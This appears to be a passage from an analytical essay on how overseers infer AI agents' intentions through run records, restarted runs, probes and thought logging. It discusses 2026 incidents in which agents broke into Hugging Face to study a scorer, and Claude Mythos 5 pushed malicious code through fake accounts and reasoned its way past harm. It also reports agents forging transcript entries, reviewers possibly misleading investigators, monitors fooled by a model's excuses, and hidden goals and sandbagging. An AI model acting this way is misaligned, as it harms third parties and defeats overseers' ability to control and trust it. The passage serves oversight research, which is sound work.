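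The probe may have worked as intended. It was meant to detect statements that the model believed to be false, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model may, in a sense, have believed that it had no hidden goal. They found something similar in a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The AUROC was 63% when they only asked the model about its goal, but 93% when they first gave it a mathematics problem, so that the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

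It is debatable whether the Bird Labs model intends to mislead business customers while it is talking to a free user. In one respect it resembles Clara, who was disposed to decide on a trip to Boston if anyone suggested it but had not yet decided. However, its training had already fixed what it would do, so it is more like a shopkeeper who has a settled policy of overcharging tourists and is currently serving a local. Either way, an overseer who tested the model only as a free user would be wrong to conclude that it was safe for businesses.

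A simplified example shows how a disposition can leave no trace. Suppose that part of a network adds up evidence that a certain phrase has appeared and passes on max(0, x − 10), where x is the total. On ordinary text, x might be 2 or 7, so the output is 0. If the phrase appears and x rises to 12, the output is 2, which makes the agent delete the backups. Until then, the activations that this part passes on are the same as they would be if it had no connection to the backups. Averaging 200 of these outputs doesn't help, because they are all zero. Real networks are rarely this simple, and the AUROC of 75% with free users suggests that the Bird Labs model's goal left a faint trace.

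The surgical patient whose brain activity had stopped posed a similar problem, but her doctors could wait until she woke and ask about her plans. An overseer may not know what would activate a model's disposition, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. Reading whole runs instead of snapshots will not reveal the disposition if nothing in them activates it. The overseer can search for an input that does, study the weights, or look into how the developers trained the model.

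## Inferring intent from whole runs (2025–2026)

Suppose that at step 140 the database agent deletes a backup nobody asked it to touch. The engineer can read the full record of the run, including the model's written reasoning, to see what led to the deletion. She can also restart the agent from step 130 a hundred times and count how often it deletes the backup. Or she can change one thing before each restart, such as telling the agent there is plenty of disk space, and see whether the count changes.

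### Reading, restarting and changing a run

The record may show the kind of order that Anscombe found in the actions of the man at the pump. If the agent checked the free disk space at step 131, listed the largest files at step 135 and deleted the largest one at step 140, it was probably making room for the new copy. But the record covers only one occasion, and because the program picks tokens at random, the deletion could have been a fluke or already almost certain at step 130.

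The engineer can check whether the deletion was a fluke by restarting the agent many times from the same step. Ryle distinguished a skilful shot from a lucky one by looking at the soldier's other shots. A soldier tires and learns between shots, but the engineer can give every restarted run exactly the same weights and context. If the agent deletes the backup in 90 of 100 runs restarted from step 130, it had a strong tendency to do so at that step. If it does so in only 4 of 100 runs restarted from step 100, something between the two steps increased the tendency. She needs many runs to measure the tendency, but the agent already had it at the step she restarted from.

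Even a count of 90 does not show that the agent deleted the backup on purpose, since it might misread the file's name every time. But if the count falls to 2 when the agent learns that there is plenty of space, it was deleting the backup to make room. This is roughly how Ward and colleagues define acting with an intention.

*Model incrimination* is one name for investigating a model's motives in this way. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that changing the prompt or the environment was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about a motive. In one case, DeepSeek R1 turned out to be deceiving to stay consistent with its supposed earlier behaviour, which was made up. But it is hard to know exactly what a change alters. For example, telling the database agent about the disk space might also suggest to it that someone is watching the disk. The paper therefore recommends combining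 several methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

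OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way. They targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other runs of the same test there.

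One episode comes close to a test with a changed condition. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's servers were also connected to the programs in the test, so that the agents could replace those programs with easier ones. It asked others to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if the attack was only a means of replacing the programs. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. Restarting the agent and telling it that there was a connection could have shown which explanation was right, but Wijk and colleagues had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents.

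The conclusion about the motive is fairly firm, because it makes sense of what many agents wrote and did over several days. We learn much less about what else the agents would have done. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. But the investigation did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and reading alone could hardly have answered that.

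The incident also suggests that a whole run can be too short a period to examine. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer took over its research. In 9 of 30 runs chosen at random, the agent had received an assignment from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. Someone who read only one of those runs might have seen an agent doing a small job whose purpose was recorded in another agent's notes. We could say that a single plan passed from agent to agent, or that each agent formed its own plan after reading what another had written. Either way, an overseer would have had to read the runs together to understand what they were for.

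### Restarting Mythos 5's attack

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar problem in the same month. It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required it to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. UK AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

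In the most serious case, it attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to put malicious code into software that other people would install. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were "personas", characters in the exercise. If it believed this, it did not know whom it was attacking, like Louis when he ran over his uncle. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that UK AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood it was acting in the real world.

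In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run under different conditions. In a long run, a program often replaces the earlier text with a summary to keep the context short. They produced such a summary at the point when Mythos 5 was about to submit its code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program made up realistic results for its actions so that nothing it did reached the internet.

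Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. If its true rate of continuing had been 88%, this would have happened only 4% of the time (0.88^25 = 0.04), so its tendency to continue was very strong. "Continuing" includes preparing a further attack, so Mythos 5 may not have submitted malicious code in every run.

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 the same summaries but asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise instead of letting it continue. About four clarifications led it to say, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but did not change what it did when allowed to continue.

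A direct prohibition had much more effect. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They still found those three worrying, although they noted that such an instruction would usually be in the prompt rather than a summary. Together, the results suggest that Mythos 5 was disposed to carry on unless told to stop, and that it made little difference whether the maintainer was real.

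DeepSeek R1 tended to stay consistent with its past behaviour, and the same tendency may partly explain why Mythos 5 continued its attacks. Each restarted run began partway through an attack, with a summary of what the model had already done. But Järviniemi and colleagues also tested Mythos 5 in 100 simulated scenarios that began with a summary of failed attempts to solve an exercise. Even with no attack under way, it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of those runs.

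They also gave the summaries of Mythos 5's run to other models. Across ten models and every number of clarifications they tried, 42% of the runs continued the attack. Mythos 5 continued it most consistently, while Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never did. A plan that one model had begun could therefore pass to another in a summary, but whether the second model continued it depended on its weights. This is good evidence that an agent's standing intention lies in its context and weights together.

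### Did Mythos 5 know what it was doing?

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying that he was not. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that no responsible exercise would require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. This argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise required the attack.

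They identified 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They took this one-sidedness as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reached whatever conclusion would let it continue.

One could reply that Mythos 5 knew it was in a hacking exercise, where much of what it met really was simulated, so its honest mistakes would also have tended toward treating real things as simulated. But it gave bad reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models in the same situation. It also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, although it had found no good evidence for this. These results suggest that working on the task affected its conclusions. They do not show that it attacked *because* of those conclusions, since it also attacked when it would have said the maintainer was real.

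I think a simpler explanation than self-deception fits many of the runs. When models attacked, they considered possible harm to real people in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 may have had a standing belief that the maintainer was real, which became active when it was asked directly but not while it was working. Similarly, someone who knows that the library closes early on Fridays may still drive there on a Friday evening. This would still be a serious failing in an agent.

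If this is right, asking an agent a question is a less reliable way to learn what it is doing than waking Ana is. The question changes the course of the run, and Mythos 5's answer was a poor guide to what it did when it kept working without being asked. The wording of the question also mattered. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where they said it would. But when the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

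The evidence that Mythos 5 was disposed to continue this attack is therefore strong, but the evidence about why is weaker. Much of the latter comes from the model's own words, and Järviniemi and colleagues had no detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic assessed the same incident independently, but the two groups shared and discussed their findings, so any agreement between them should not count as two separate confirmations.

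### Models that held back

In the 100 simulated scenarios, neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, so they would look equally safe if researchers only counted attacks. But when Opus 5.5 held back, it mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that there were practical obstacles. Reading the reasoning can suggest a difference in dispositions that the counts do not show, because a model held back only by obstacles would attack without them. Researchers could test for this difference by removing the obstacles.

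The models' suspicion that they were being tested might also explain the Opus 5.5 result. Anthropic's newer models often suspected that the scenarios were tests of their behavior, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that holds back because it thinks it is being tested might not hold back elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two explanations. Doing so would require changing only whether a model thinks it is in a test, and a capable model may notice the attempt.

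OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an extreme case of this problem. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but we cannot tell whether it would have done so if it had thought the results were genuine. Still, an overseer should not dismiss bad conduct just because a model writes that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote this when it was wrong, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found signs of such thinking in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, where the model was doing real work.

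Rare conduct is also hard to rule out by counting. Järviniemi and colleagues did 300 runs of Opus 5.5. If its true rate of attack in such scenarios were 0.5% and the runs were independent, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no attacks (0.995^300 = 0.22). Over a million runs, the same rate would produce about 5,000 attacks.

### Thought logging

Restarted runs show what an agent tends to do but not directly what it believes or wants. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim, thought logging, which would keep a running record of an AI system's most relevant attitudes, such as its beliefs, goals and intentions. He regards this as a long-term project on which researchers can already make some progress.

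The log would have to contain whole thoughts, not just concepts. If a probe detects both "kill" and "humans" in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The log would also have to record the model's attitude toward each thought. An overseer who learned that a model was representing an earthquake would want to know whether the model believed one had happened or was trying to cause one.

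An entry in a log can be based on more than the step it describes. At step 117 of the database run, the entry "intends to move the database" might be based on the engineer's instruction at step 1 and the notes in the context, as well as the activations at step 117. Entries could also need revising. An agent that opens an account and later uses it to praise its own code may have intended this from the beginning, or thought of it only after opening the account. Someone writing the log step by step might have to leave that open until there was more evidence.

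Philosophers worked on a similar problem before language models existed. Chalmers describes a thought experiment by David Lewis, in which we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out from them what he believes, wants and means. Davidson had posed a harder version, in which the interpreter has only Karl's behaviour. A long-standing objection, which owes most to W. V. Quine's work on translation, is that the facts may fit more than one answer equally well. If so, there is no single correct log to discover, even with a complete record of every number a model computes.

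Mythos 5 shows how this could matter. One log might record a belief that the maintainer was simulated and an intention to attack a character in an exercise, while another might record a belief that he was real and an intention to attack him anyway. The model's written reasoning often supports the first log, and its answers to direct questions support the second under many clarifications. Further experiments might show which log is correct, in which case we just don't know enough yet. But they might not. We usually attribute beliefs to people on the assumption that what they say and what they do will roughly agree. When the two differ as much as they did here, "believes that the maintainer is real" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

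Davidson accepted some indeterminacy and thought it harmless, comparing it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. That comparison works if two logs record the same facts in different ways. The two logs for Mythos 5 don't seem to, because they imply different remedies. Better information would have helped if the model was mistaken, but not if it didn't care.

Whichever log is right, the restarted runs show that better information did not stop the attack and that a prohibition usually did. An overseer could record these tendencies without deciding what Mythos 5 believed. Such a record would be less than Chalmers hopes for, though he expects that researchers may have to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories for AI systems. But it would be more useful than a log with a confident entry about a belief that did not affect what the model did.

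### The case against waiting for the whole run

The most obvious drawback is that the harm may happen before anyone can infer the intent. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and then discovered what the agents had been doing. By then Mythos 5 had submitted its malicious code. UK AISI did not publish its analysis of why the model had done this until October, and could offer only a likely explanation.

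An investigator must also find the right run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs. Anthropic checked those runs in August and found the fourth case, which had taken place in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2%. It found no other cases as serious as these four.

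Close reading is expensive even when investigators know where to look. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the reviewer's account did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some reviewers had deliberately misled them.

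Automated monitors can have the same weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. So giving a monitor more of the record can make its verdict worse if the added material is the agent's own excuses. An overseer could have one monitor read only the actions and another read the reasoning as well, then review the cases where they disagree. In the attack on the maintainer, the fake accounts would have looked bad to anyone who had not read Mythos 5's justification for them.

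How far written reasoning can be trusted seems to vary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, even while trying to fool a scorer they thought would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so the agents had not learned to worry about who might read it. The records of the agents' actions were less reliable, since about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that the agents had created. The entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers could have missed subtler ones.

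An overseer who cannot read every run closely could use pooled activation scores to choose which ones to read, but she would miss whatever the probe missed. UK AISI has added monitoring by language models to its evaluations, but it also treats secure test environments as essential. An agent with no route to the open internet cannot attack a stranger's project, whatever it intends and however long an attack would take to discover.
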